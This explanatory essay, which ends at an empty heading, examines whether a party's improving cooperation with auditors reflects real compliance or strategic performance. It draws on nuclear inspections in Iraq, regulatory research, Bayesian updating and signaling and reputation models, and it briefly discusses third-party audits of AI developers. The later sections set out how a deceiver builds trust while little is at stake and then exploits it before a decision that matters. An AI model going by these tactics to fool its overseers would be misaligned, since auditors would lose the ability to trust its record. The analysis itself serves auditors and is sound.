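# Interpreting improved cooperation by an audited party: real compliance or strategic performance

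## What auditors mean by cooperation and by compliance

Broadly, an audit is an outsider's check on whether a state, a firm or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) complies with a rule. Auditors rarely see everything the audited party does, so they also consider how well it cooperates, such as whether it lets them in, answers their questions and hands over its records. A party often becomes more cooperative over a series of audits. It may have started to obey the rule, or it may have learned what auditors like to see.

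In November 1990, three months into its occupation of Kuwait and under UN sanctions, Iraq still let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material out of weapons. A British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament soon afterwards that the inspectors had accounted for all the material they were monitoring (Hansard, 1990). This was more cooperation than one might have expected from a government in that position. It could equally well mean that Iraq was still keeping its promise to use nuclear material peacefully, or that it had something to hide and wanted to keep the inspectors content.

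According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted to UN inspectors that they had meant to divert all their highly enriched uranium, about 26 kilograms, once that inspection was over. The IAEA found that most of the secret weapons work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre.

### Two kinds of conduct

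Cooperation is what a party does to help the auditor, such as giving access, answering questions, handing over records and reporting its own violations. Compliance is obeying the rule, whether or not the auditor can see the party's conduct. In November 1990, for example, Iraq was cooperating but not complying.

A party can also comply without cooperating. Suppose a chemical plant stays within its discharge permit all year, but its managers keep inspectors waiting at the gate and its lawyers answer only what they are asked. They may be worried about lawsuits, or about a competitor learning the recipe. Nuclear inspection treats concern about trade secrets as legitimate. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes "managed access", under which a state may ask for arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do their job.

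Cooperation is often a legal duty in its own right. The IAEA defines non-compliance as any violation by a state of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, and those obligations include reporting on time and admitting inspectors. Under this definition, a state that refuses to admit inspectors is non-compliant even if all its uranium is where it should be. A narrower definition of compliance, as keeping the rule that the audit exists to protect, is more useful for judging how much a party's cooperation reveals. Otherwise, cooperation would count as evidence of compliance simply because it is part of compliance.

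### Process and substance

In *An Update on Inspection*, Hans Blix (2003), who then led the UN inspectors in Iraq, distinguished cooperation on process from cooperation on substance. The distinction works well outside Iraq too. Cooperation on process covers practical matters such as prompt access, transport, office space, and working procedures. Cooperation on substance means helping to resolve the inspectors' questions, either by producing the forbidden items or by supplying evidence that none remain.

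People who work in business regulation have reached a similar view. Companies under investigation in the United States can earn lower penalties by cooperating, and a columnist in CEP Magazine (2022), a compliance trade journal, compared several dictionary definitions of the word. The weakest was doing what someone asks, which a speaker from the US Justice Department had called the bare minimum, worth no credit. Maximum credit goes to a firm that reports its own violation, investigates it fully and starts repairing the damage before the government begins investigating.

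The two grades can differ for a long time. A party can give the auditor full access on ten successive visits and still leave the same questions unanswered as on the first. The IAEA partly combines the two grades in its planning. "The nature and scope of cooperation" is one of six factors that shape its inspection plan for a state, and the examples it gives are the timeliness and completeness of the state's reports (partly substance) and how easily inspectors get in (process).

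Cooperation on substance is more useful to the auditor, but it isn't compliance either, because the answers can be false. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and nuclear material borrowed from another plant for the duration of the inspection. In each case the party appears to be producing what the auditor asked for.

### Correct and complete

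Most audits start from a declaration, the party's own account of what it has or has done. An auditor can ask whether the declaration is correct (what it contains is true) and whether it is complete (it leaves nothing out). In November 1990, Iraq's account of its safeguarded uranium was correct, but its account of its nuclear programme was far from complete.

Correctness is a tractable problem because the declaration doubles as a list to sample from. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is

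n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items on the list, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency is willing to accept, and D is the smallest number of items a cheat would have to tamper with to get the amount he wants. Take a store with 100 containers, each supposed to hold 2 kilograms of plutonium. The agency treats 8 kilograms as the quantity from which a bomb might be possible, so a cheat has to empty four containers. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must check 44 containers. For a 50% chance they need 16, and for 20% only 6. (The formula assumes that an inspector who measures an empty container will recognise it as empty.)

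An auditor can't use random sampling to check that a state's declaration is complete, because nobody can draw a sample from buildings the state has never mentioned. The auditor has to look for traces of what is missing, such as particles on a wall, an odd purchase abroad or a structure in a satellite image. Finding none may mean only that it looked in the wrong place. The IAEA's wording reflects this uncertainty. Its strongest verdict on a state, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities, rests on finding "no indications" of undeclared material or work, and the agency says it cannot give absolute assurance.

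It is also slow. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported on a year when 136 states had accepted both the standard inspection agreement and the wider access described below. The agency could draw the broader conclusion for 74 of them. It had not finished evaluating the other 62, which is not an accusation against them.

An honest party also has a problem, because it cannot directly show inspectors that something is absent. When records are incomplete, the party may be unable to prove its compliance and the inspectors may be unable to confirm it. According to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003), Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that many banned items in Iraq remained unaccounted for. He said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he would not rule it out.

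### The bodies that do the checking

Nuclear safeguards are the oldest and most elaborate of the audit systems relevant here. The IAEA applied them in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under a comprehensive agreement, the standard form for states without nuclear weapons, the state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors examine the records, take their own measurements and install seals and cameras. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points". They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, though the agency may make some visits unannounced. If the agency isn't satisfied with the state's information, it can seek a special inspection after consulting the state.

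For a long time the system concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and it missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. In response, the IAEA's Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. This supplementary agreement was meant to let inspectors check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of related equipment. Inspectors can ask for access to further locations on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting, and can swipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. They still cannot search at will, and the protocol bars the agency from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

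The UN inspections of Iraq gave auditors far more power over a single state. Security Council resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction before sanctions could be lifted. A UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear weapons. The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, and none worked in Iraq again until November 2002, when UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, arrived under Blix with the right to enter military bases, presidential sites and private homes. By February 2003 more than 250 staff were in Iraq, including about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors and 15 from the IAEA, according to the National Security Archive's text of Blix's next briefing.

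Chemical weapons have had their own standing inspection system since the 1990s. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after a war that had "propelled the negotiations towards their final end", according to a conference volume on the chemical and biological disarmament website The Trench (2018). Member states declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague check the declarations and watch the stocks being destroyed. A member that suspects another can also request a "challenge inspection" at a place the suspect never declared.

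Environmental and workplace-health inspectors have a different problem, because there are few of them and many firms to cover. They visit sites, take samples, read records and talk to staff, with powers that vary by country and statute. Much of what they know comes from the firm's own monitoring, such as its readings of what leaves a chimney or outflow pipe. Where authorities also reduce penalties for cooperation, a firm has a reason to look helpful regardless of what it discharges.

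Outside evaluation of AI developers is the newest setting and the least settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper presents this as something to build. As of January 2026, most assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave outsiders such as METR or Apollo Research more access typically did so under individually negotiated contracts, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. This gave them more say in their own assessment than any state has under the Additional Protocol.

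Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to rely on the developer's word. They place the best current practice at the first level. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and they judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor who draws conclusions from cooperation can make two errors. One is to trust a party engaged in strategic performance, which means cooperating to influence the auditor while the forbidden conduct continues or stays hidden. The other is to distrust a party that complies. The IAEA uses statisticians' names for these errors. Its tests start from the assumption that no material is missing, so a false alarm is a Type I error and a missed diversion is a Type II error.

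The agency doesn't treat the two errors alike. It generally sets the false alarm probability for its measurement tests at around 1%, to limit the number of spurious discrepancies its staff must investigate. Its sampling plans aim for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, so a plan at the lowest level would, on its own, miss a diversion about four times in five. These figures apply to single tests, and the agency runs many, so they are not its overall odds of detecting a diversion. But someone had to decide how much of each error to accept, and an auditor who judges cooperation by intuition makes the same decision without recording it.

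Trusting a party that is only performing cooperation gives it time to continue its violations. In December 1990 another member of Parliament asked Hogg to seek a report on the reliability of the IAEA's inspection in Iraq. He declined, saying "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990). Eleven months later, he told the House that Iraq had circumvented those safeguards in pursuit of a nuclear weapon, although the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion (Hansard, 1991). The discovery "severely shook public confidence" in the whole non-proliferation regime, according to *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime*, an article in *Arms Control Today*. Misplaced trust can also be harder to correct, because once the IAEA has drawn its broader conclusion for a state, it may reduce inspection measures at some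 facilities there, making it less likely to find out if the conclusion is wrong.

Distrusting a party that is complying first harms that party and the people who live under it. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place while its disarmament file stayed open, and Blix acknowledged that they "took a severe toll". How far Iraq was complying at any given point is a difficult question, but the sanctions did harm regardless of the answer. Inspectors who keep returning to an honest party also have less time to inspect others. Distrust can also discourage parties that are deciding whether to open up. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons on its own initiative, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 (US Department of Energy, 2021), and, in Blix's account, welcomed inspectors as a way of creating confidence in what it had done. A government in that position opens its files in order to be believed,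 so it has much less reason to open them if it expects the auditor to doubt whatever it shows.

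## The competing explanations for improved cooperation

South Africa opened its files after it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Other parties cooperate more for reasons that have little to do with compliance. At first, the two cases look much the same to the auditor, who gets access sooner and receives answers on time.

In the earlier example of the chemical plant with a discharge permit, the managers used to keep inspectors waiting. At the fourth annual inspection, a guard waves the inspectors through, the records are already on the table, and the environmental manager volunteers a list of small leaks. At least six things could have happened since the third inspection to explain the change, and each should lead the inspectors to expect something different at the fifth.

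### The party has changed its conduct

The plant may now be keeping to its permit, so its managers have less to fear from an inspection. Perhaps a new director cares about the river, a higher fine has made pollution unprofitable, or the plant has bought the treatment equipment it lacked. In a model by the management scholars Olga Hawn and Ioannis Ioannou, decision-makers consider how important an issue is and what they would gain or lose by acting on it, and this determines whether the organisation responds substantively, symbolically or not at all. A plant that used to fail because it couldn't afford to comply may improve a great deal without its managers' attitudes changing.

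The reason a party began cooperating more affects how long the improvement will last. *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) describes two main theories of why people comply, a "logic of consequences" and a "logic of appropriateness". A director who follows the logic of consequences treats his company's waste because the fine costs more than the treatment. One who follows the logic of appropriateness does it because she thinks a decent company doesn't poison a river. If the government halves the fine, the first director may go back to polluting, even though his earlier cooperation was sincere.

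If the plant really has changed, inspectors should find roughly the same things on a surprise visit as on an announced one. The plant should also report more problems for a while, because staff who start looking properly will discover old ones, and then fewer as they fix them.

### The party is performing

If the cooperation is strategic performance, the plant is still polluting and its managers are cooperating in the hope of getting something in return. They may want fewer inspections or a penalty lifted, as Iraq's government wanted UN sanctions lifted. They may also need time to finish a profitable contract, or hope that an industry that seems cooperative can persuade legislators not to adopt stricter rules.

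In many fields, American law similarly rewards companies by reducing or removing their liability if they can show that they have "effective" internal compliance structures, such as codes of conduct and training programmes. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argues that the signs of an effective programme are "easily mimicked" and that courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works. A firm that profits from misconduct can copy these signs to reduce its liability and continue the misconduct.

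Krawiec gives the example of a hospital whose African-American employees sued over discriminatory decisions by its managers. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the hospital couldn't be liable for punitive damages, because it had an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance policy and a diversity training programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, failing to prevent an offence does not, by itself, make a compliance programme ineffective. This rule is fair to honest firms, since any large organisation will have some violations, but it weakens the most obvious evidence against dishonest ones.

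If a party's cooperation is a performance, it should improve before a decision on penalties and decline after a favorable one. The party will tend to admit what the auditor already knows or is about to find. It will delay surprise visits, except at places where it has nothing to hide.

### The party obeys only where someone is watching

Suppose the plant treats the waste that leaves through the main pipe, where inspectors take their samples, and pumps the rest into a ditch at night. The compliance at the main pipe is real, and it makes the river cleaner. If the inspectors start sampling the ditch, the managers may well clean that up too.

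Research on Australian nursing homes gives this explanation some support. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives and compared their expectations of detection and punishment with their homes' self-reported and officially recorded compliance. Executives who thought violations were certain to be detected had somewhat better compliance on both measures, but the expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no detectable difference. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, used panel data on 410 homes inspected between 1988 and 1990 and again found partial support for the effect of expected detection.

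One would expect these results if homes behave well where inspectors look, but the results can't show how the homes behave elsewhere. The official record contains what inspectors saw, so a home that behaved well only during inspections would have an excellent record.

Closer monitoring can also make a party less cooperative. *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance* (Valerie Braithwaite and Monika Reinhart, 2013) found in longitudinal data on taxpayers that people who perceived a stronger deterrent evaded less tax, but those who mainly felt oppressed by the threat responded with defiance. An inspectorate that doubles its visits could therefore see conduct improve while cooperation declines.

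### The party has learned to prepare for audits

When cooperation improves, inspectors may be measuring how good the plant's staff have become at being inspected. By the fourth inspection, the staff know which records the inspectors will request and which questions they always ask. They have a checklist and rehearse the week before. Much of this is innocent, because an honest plant also wants the inspection to go quickly.

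Employment law shows how audited parties can tailor their preparation to an auditor's questions. In its 1999 *Kolstad* decision, the US Supreme Court let employers avoid some punitive damages by showing good-faith efforts to obey anti-discrimination law. According to Krawiec, employees' lawyers and the federal enforcement agency then began asking how much an employer had spent on diversity training, what the sessions covered and how expert the trainers were. An employer can have good answers to all of these questions without changing whom it hires or promotes. Help was already widely available, with more than 5,000 diversity trainers and consultants in 1995 by one estimate Krawiec cites.

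Preparation makes the expected visit go well, but the old disorder should return if the inspectors come a month early or ask for an unfamiliar record. Neither that disorder nor the earlier tidy binders would show whether the plant is polluting.

### The party is divided

So far the plant has appeared as a single actor with a single intention. Zaelke and Higdon think compliance research still needs to break both the state and the firm down into their parts. The plant's director may order full disclosure while a shift supervisor, who ran the night-time pumping and expects to lose his job over it, hides the logbook. Or the director may conceal information while a technician tells the inspector everything. Officials in Iraq also had conflicting aims after 1991.

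When the audited party is internally divided, the evidence will often be inconsistent. For example, one building may pass a surprise visit while the next fails, or an engineer may informally contradict the written declaration.

Leaders may also claim a division within the organisation that doesn't exist, or that they allowed to develop. Krawiec observes that a compliance programme can help a firm present itself as the victim of its own employee. Barings, a British bank, was ruined by trading losses in Singapore. Its management claimed not to have known about the account that held the trades, or that the S$1.7 billion the bank had sent to Singapore was to cover them. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister concluded in 1995 that the claim, even if true, strongly suggested that key managers had been grossly negligent or wilfully blind.

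### Nothing has changed

The party may be behaving exactly as before, while the audit has become easier. Suppose that at the third inspection the inspectors made 20 requests, eight of them for sensitive material such as night-shift logs. The plant met all 12 routine requests and two of the sensitive ones, or 70% of the total. A year later a smaller team also made 20 requests, but only four were sensitive. The plant met all 16 routine requests and one of the sensitive ones, or 85% of the total, but it had refused three-quarters of the sensitive requests both times.

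Cooperation can also appear to improve by luck, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Bad luck, such as a pump that failed the day before or two clerks off sick, is usually part of the reason for an exceptionally bad result. That luck probably won't recur, so the next result will tend to be better even if nobody changes anything.

If the number of missing records at each of 36 plants were the total of two dice rolled at each audit, the average would be 7. In a typical round, six of the plants would have 10 or more, with an average of about 10.7. If the inspectors sent those six a stern letter, their average should drop to 7 at the next audit, about a third lower, and the chance that any one of them did better than before would be about 88%. The letter would seem to have worked very well, even though the counts would still depend only on the dice.

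Real plants differ from each other in lasting ways, so a bad result does say something about the next one. If the spread of results stays the same from one audit to the next, a simple estimate is

expected next result = μ + r(x − μ),

where μ is the average across all plants, x is this plant's latest result, and r is the correlation between one audit's results and the next. With dice r is 0. Suppose that r is 0.5, the average is 7 and this plant had 11 missing records. Its expected next result is 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9, which is two fewer missing records with no change at the plant.

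Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for a long run of improvement. If each audit's luck is independent and the differences between plants are stable, a plant's results improve once after a bad audit and then level off. When a plant improves steadily over five or six audits, either the plant or the auditors are doing something differently.

### How common performance is

Scholars of regulation disagree about how often people merely perform for an authority. Valerie Braithwaite, in a chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (2017), is fairly optimistic. She describes five "motivational postures", which are signals that people send to an authority about how far they accept its control:

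- Commitment: they believe in the authority's mission and feel bound to support it.
- Capitulation: they do as they are told because they don't want trouble.
- Resistance: they object to how the authority does its job, often because they want fairer treatment.
- Disengagement: they ignore the authority and carry on as usual.
- Game playing: they look for loopholes and ways round the rules.

Game playing is the closest of these to strategic performance. Valerie Braithwaite considers game playing and disengagement less common than resistance but far more threatening to a regulator, and research has linked both to breaking the law. Commitment and capitulation tend to be strong in a democracy. Braithwaite's research group studied Australian taxpayers and found that most didn't cheat, even though their chances of detection and likely penalties were so low that cheating was rational.

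On this view, improved cooperation usually reflects some real acceptance of the rule, even if only capitulation, which is still enough to keep a river clean. But a person can hold several postures at once, and these "ebb and flow". A plant manager who was committed last year may be resistant this year because an inspector was rude to him.

The literature on symbolic compliance is more pessimistic. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating policies, offices and grievance procedures that signalled attention to the law. Employers often gave the new offices no real authority, and the studies the paper reviews found that such structures were often ineffective. Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a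 lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries between the law and the organisation. Krawiec sees all three in financial regulation as well.

The researchers disagree partly because they study different things. Valerie Braithwaite asks how people feel about an authority, while Edelman and Krawiec ask whether an organisation's structures do any good. Sincere people can run a useless training programme, and Krawiec accepts that most managers "no doubt" have a genuine commitment to preventing violations. She puts more weight than Edelman on deliberate mimicry. In Edelman's explanation, managers, lawyers and judges can all come to believe that compliance means having the structures.

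None of this lets us estimate how often a newly cooperative party is performing. Valerie Braithwaite's optimism seems a reasonable starting point for ordinary taxpayers, but it is much less safe for a large organisation that faces a vague rule and gains a lot by looking compliant. A formal compliance programme does little to show whether an organisation is honest or performing because, as Krawiec points out, the same rewards and penalties push honest firms to adopt one too.

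Auditors may also be too easily impressed by signs of compliance. Krieger and colleagues analysed a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge treated their compliance structures, such as policies, as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether they worked. This is a correlation, and a judge who already favours the employer may mention its policies to justify the decision. But an earlier study of the same data found that judges were especially likely to look for such signs when they had to evaluate something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent. Auditors face the same problem when they can't observe the conduct they are judging.

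### Whether performance can become real

A party that begins by performing may end up complying. If the plant hires its environmental manager purely to impress the inspectors, it still employs someone whose job is to care about discharges, and who may start to argue with the director about them. A court or the next director can also read the records she keeps for show. New recruits learn the sampling routine as normal practice, without hearing that it began as a performance.

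There is some evidence for this. *Resisting or Governing Risk*, a paper on the regulation of professional work, cites studies in which rules changed people's daily work, and others in which professionals complied ceremonially to protect their autonomy. Research reviewed by Krieger and colleagues found that some formal structures do increase the number of women and minorities in management. These structures held the employer accountable for tangible goals. Examples include agreements with the federal contracts regulator that set targets and timetables for hiring and promotion. However, such agreements involve a regulator from the start, so their success is weak evidence that a purely cosmetic programme will mature on its own.

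The same research found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minorities did little for the people they were meant to help, and may have harmed some of them. Yet as such structures became normal, judges increasingly treated them as relevant and deferred to them. Edelman calls this process "legal endogeneity", in which ideas about compliance that begin inside organisations end up shaping the law that is supposed to govern them. An auditor can make the same mistake over a long series of visits, gradually lowering the standard to match the party's practice and then concluding that the party has met it.

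Strategic performance is therefore most likely to become real compliance when an outsider holds the organisation to a measurable result. For the chemical plant, that would be the amount of waste in the river rather than the number of staff who have attended a course on waste.

### What the auditor should see next

More than one explanation can be true at once. A plant that has cleaned up its discharges will probably also have become better at preparing for visits. A shrewd performer can also imitate some signs of honesty, and the environmental manager's list of small leaks would be an easy way to do it. An admission is stronger evidence of honesty if it is damaging and the inspectors had little chance of finding the problem themselves. Even so, the explanations lead to different expectations about three things an auditor can observe.

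| Explanation | Surprise visits | Unfavourable disclosures | Conduct after attention lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party has changed its conduct | Results much like those of announced visits | More at first, as staff find old problems, then fewer; some that the auditor would not have found | Stays good while the new leader, incentive or equipment remains |
| The party is performing | Delays, or good results only where there is nothing to hide | Minor, or already known to the auditor | Violations continue, and cooperation drops once the party has what it wanted |
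| The party obeys only where watched | Violations at unfamiliar times and places | Almost none about unwatched places | Gets worse quickly in the places that used to be watched |
| The party has learned to prepare | Untidy records and slow answers; conduct could be good or bad | Few and well presented, with little that is new | Same as before, good or bad, while the preparation fades |
| The party is divided | Good in some places and bad in others | Contradictory, or from unexpected people | Depends on which group controls the site |
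| Nothing has changed | Same as before, if the auditor asks for the same things | No lasting change | Same as before |

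## How far a run of cooperation should change an auditor's estimate

Suppose the chemical plant's inspectors have narrowed the explanations down to two. Either the plant keeps to its permit, or it is performing. They have just had a smooth visit and want to know how much more confident they should be that the plant complies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

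odds of compliance after the visit = odds before the visit × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the party complies than if it is performing. Odds convert to a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the two, so odds of 3 to 1 are 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the inspectors begin with a 50% estimate that the plant is really complying, which is odds of 1 to 1. A visit goes smoothly with probability 0.95 if the plant is complying, since minor mishaps still occur, and with probability 0.80 if it is only performing compliance. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so after one smooth visit the odds become 1.19 to 1 and the estimate rises to 54%.

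The increase is small because most performing plants pass, as do nearly all complying plants. A bad visit would be much more informative, because only 5% of complying plants have one, against 20% of performing plants. That ratio of 0.25 would lower the estimate from 50% to 20%. The plant would then need about eight smooth visits to return to 50%, even on the generous assumption that each visit counts in full.

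### Five visits can be worth one

The inspectors can multiply the ratios if the visits are independent, meaning that once they knew which type of plant they were dealing with, the result of one visit wouldn't help them predict the next. Five smooth visits, each with a ratio of about 1.19, give a combined ratio of about 2.36 and raise the estimate to 70%.

A performer's results are unlikely to be independent from one visit to the next. A plant that hides its night-time pumping well enough to pass the first visit still has the same managers, ditch and forged logbook at the second. Suppose that any performer or complier who passes one visit passes all five. Then 80% of performers and 95% of compliers have a perfect run, the same rates as for a single visit, so the last four visits leave the estimate at 54%.

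Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose three-quarters of performers are experts who always pass, and the rest are amateurs who pass one visit in five. Performers still pass a single visit 80% of the time. Five visits expose nearly all of the amateurs but none of the experts, so the estimate rises to 56%, and it would be the same after fifty visits.

A perfect run can even count slightly against a plant. If compliers' slips are random, such as a lost key or a sick clerk, only 77% of compliers will get through five visits without one. If performers are all-or-nothing, 80% of them will. The estimate that the plant is really complying then drops from 50% to 49%, because a perfect run is slightly more common among performers.

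One surprise check would be much more informative. Suppose a complying plant passes with probability 0.9 and a performing plant with probability 0.2. A pass is then 4.5 times as likely from a complying plant, so it raises the inspectors' estimate that the plant is complying from 50% to 82%. They would need nine independent smooth visits to learn as much. A failure would lower the estimate from 50% to 11%. If five independent smooth visits had already raised it to 70%, a failure would lower it to 23%.

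### Acts that a performer can't afford

The surprise check works because a party that is only performing finds it hard to pass. Often, though, the party chooses what to show, and then it matters how much time, money and effort showing it takes. Spence (1973) analyzed this in hiring in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see her education, which takes time, money and effort to acquire.

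In his example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises an applicant's wage by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive group more than 1 and the more productive group less than 1, so only the more productive group gets the education. The threshold therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in the example.

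All of this depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, Spence points out, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. For an auditor, the equivalent condition is

cost to a complier < reward for the act < cost to a performer.

An act that meets the condition is a costly signal. Expense alone isn't enough. A plant that spends heavily on a visitor centre shows that it has money, but a polluting plant may well have more money than a compliant one.

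Opening the night-shift logs could be such an act. Suppose it costs a complying plant $20,000 in staff time and a polluting plant $100,000, because the polluter must either forge the logs convincingly or stop pumping at night. If the regulator offers a benefit worth $50,000, only complying plants will open their logs, so open logs are excellent evidence of compliance. If the regulator raises the benefit to $150,000, polluters will open theirs too, and the likelihood ratio will fall to 1 even though inspectors see more cooperation. A benefit of $10,000 would also fail, because neither type of plant would open its logs.

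So generous rewards for cooperation can destroy its value as evidence. Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the polluters do to earn the rewards. If the cheapest way is to stop pumping, the river gets cleaner, and the regulator may not much care that it can no longer tell the plants apart. But if forging logbooks is cheapest, the regulator ends up rewarding forgery. The easily copied compliance programmes that Krawiec describes seem closer to the second case.

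An auditor who demands ever more elaborate proof from parties that have already distinguished themselves adds to their burden without learning anything new. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 makes productive applicants get more education but gives no new information to the employer, which could already tell the groups apart.

Spence's employer finds out how productive a person is some time after hiring her, so it will notice if education has stopped predicting productivity. Auditors often don't get this kind of feedback. The inspectors may never learn what went into the ditch, so they could go on treating an open logbook as a sign of honesty for years after every polluter had learned to forge one.

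### Honesty while little is at stake

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a party who must repeatedly decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can show reliability only through actions. It becomes credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful, and can then sometimes gain by exploiting that credibility.

In auditing terms, the party starts each round by reporting something that the auditor can't yet check. The auditor acts on the report, and then the truth comes out. The party may be a friend, who wants the auditor to get things right, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the auditor's. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy gains from a lie if the auditor believes it, and gains more when more is at stake, but the lie exposes him and nobody believes him again.

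Now suppose there are four rounds. In the first three, which are routine, a successful lie is worth 1 to the enemy. In the fourth, the auditor decides whether to lift a sanction, and a lie is worth 10. An enemy who lies in the first round gets 1 and nothing afterward. If he waits, he can get 10 in the fourth. Even if he sees a 20% chance after each round that the relationship will end for some other reason, waiting is worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5. He therefore tells the truth in the first three rounds so that the auditor will still trust him in the fourth.

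The auditor has received three true reports, but both types would have sent them, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. An auditor who started at 50% should still be at 50% when the fourth report arrives, which is the one an enemy will lie on. The long good record is weakest as evidence just before the high-stakes decision, because it covers only occasions when lying wasn't worthwhile.

This is slightly too simple, because an auditor who understood it would ignore the fourth report. The enemy would then gain less by waiting and might lie earlier, so the auditor could learn something from an early truthful report after all. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan, the enemy often has to be unpredictable. Morris (2001) summarises the result in *Political Correctness* by saying that a hostile adviser sometimes tells the truth to invest in a reputation and sometimes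 lies to exploit it.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a numerical case adapted from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. The stakes are constant, and the temptation comes from the approaching end. A board fills a post in each of five periods. It can appoint a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, or an able one, worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board puts the chance that the able candidate is loyal at one-third, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one appointment.

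The disloyal type gets 3 in a period when he holds the post and follows his own policy, 2 when he holds it and behaves, and 1 when he is out of office and does as he likes. If he misbehaves at once, he gets 3 and then 1 in each of the other four periods, a total of 7. If he behaves for three periods, he gets 6, and the last two periods are worth 4, a total of 10. So he behaves for three periods. A loyal candidate would do the same, so the board's estimate that he is loyal stays at one-third. In the fourth period he misbehaves half the time. If he behaves, the estimate rises to one-half. In the fifth he misbehaves for certain.

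Four spotless periods have therefore raised the board's confidence from 33% to 50%. All of the increase came from the fourth period, the only one in which a disloyal candidate might have acted differently. As Salonen and Wiberg note, the board also benefits from the arrangement. It gets at least three periods of compliance from someone it would never have knowingly appointed, even if he complies only so that he can cheat in the fifth.

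The pattern is common in later work. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), trust-building in such models typically comes before exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy waits before acting on what he knows, so that his target thinks he is ignorant and becomes less careful.

Trust can also recover after deception, so a party can build and exploit it more than once. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy with two thresholds. The sender reports truthfully until trust climbs to the upper threshold, then deceives until trust falls below the lower one, and then starts rebuilding trust. If the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.7, a sender at a trust level of 0.55 could be completely honest or deceptive, depending on whether trust was last at the lower or upper threshold. The rebuilding phase would look like a steady improvement in cooperation after a bad patch. If such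 a party knows the level of trust at which an auditor relaxes, it has an obvious place to set its upper threshold.

Concern for reputation can also distort honest parties' behaviour. In Morris's model, a good adviser shares the decision-maker's goals, while a bad one always pushes in one direction. Advice in that direction lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right, because bad advisers give it more often. A good adviser who expects to be consulted again may therefore give the opposite advice, against her own judgement, so that people will listen to her next time. If she cares enough about the future, her advice carries no information. Similarly, a complying plant with a good reason to postpone a visit might not mention it, because polluters ask for postponements too. The visit would then go smoothly, but the inspectors would not learn that the plant had a reason to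 delay it.

Sobel's practical lesson is to weigh each true report by what the party could have gained by lying. An auditor should therefore give a lot of weight to a damaging admission made just before a permit renewal, and very little to ten years of accurate reports on the number of fire extinguishers.

### When a good record earns fewer inspections

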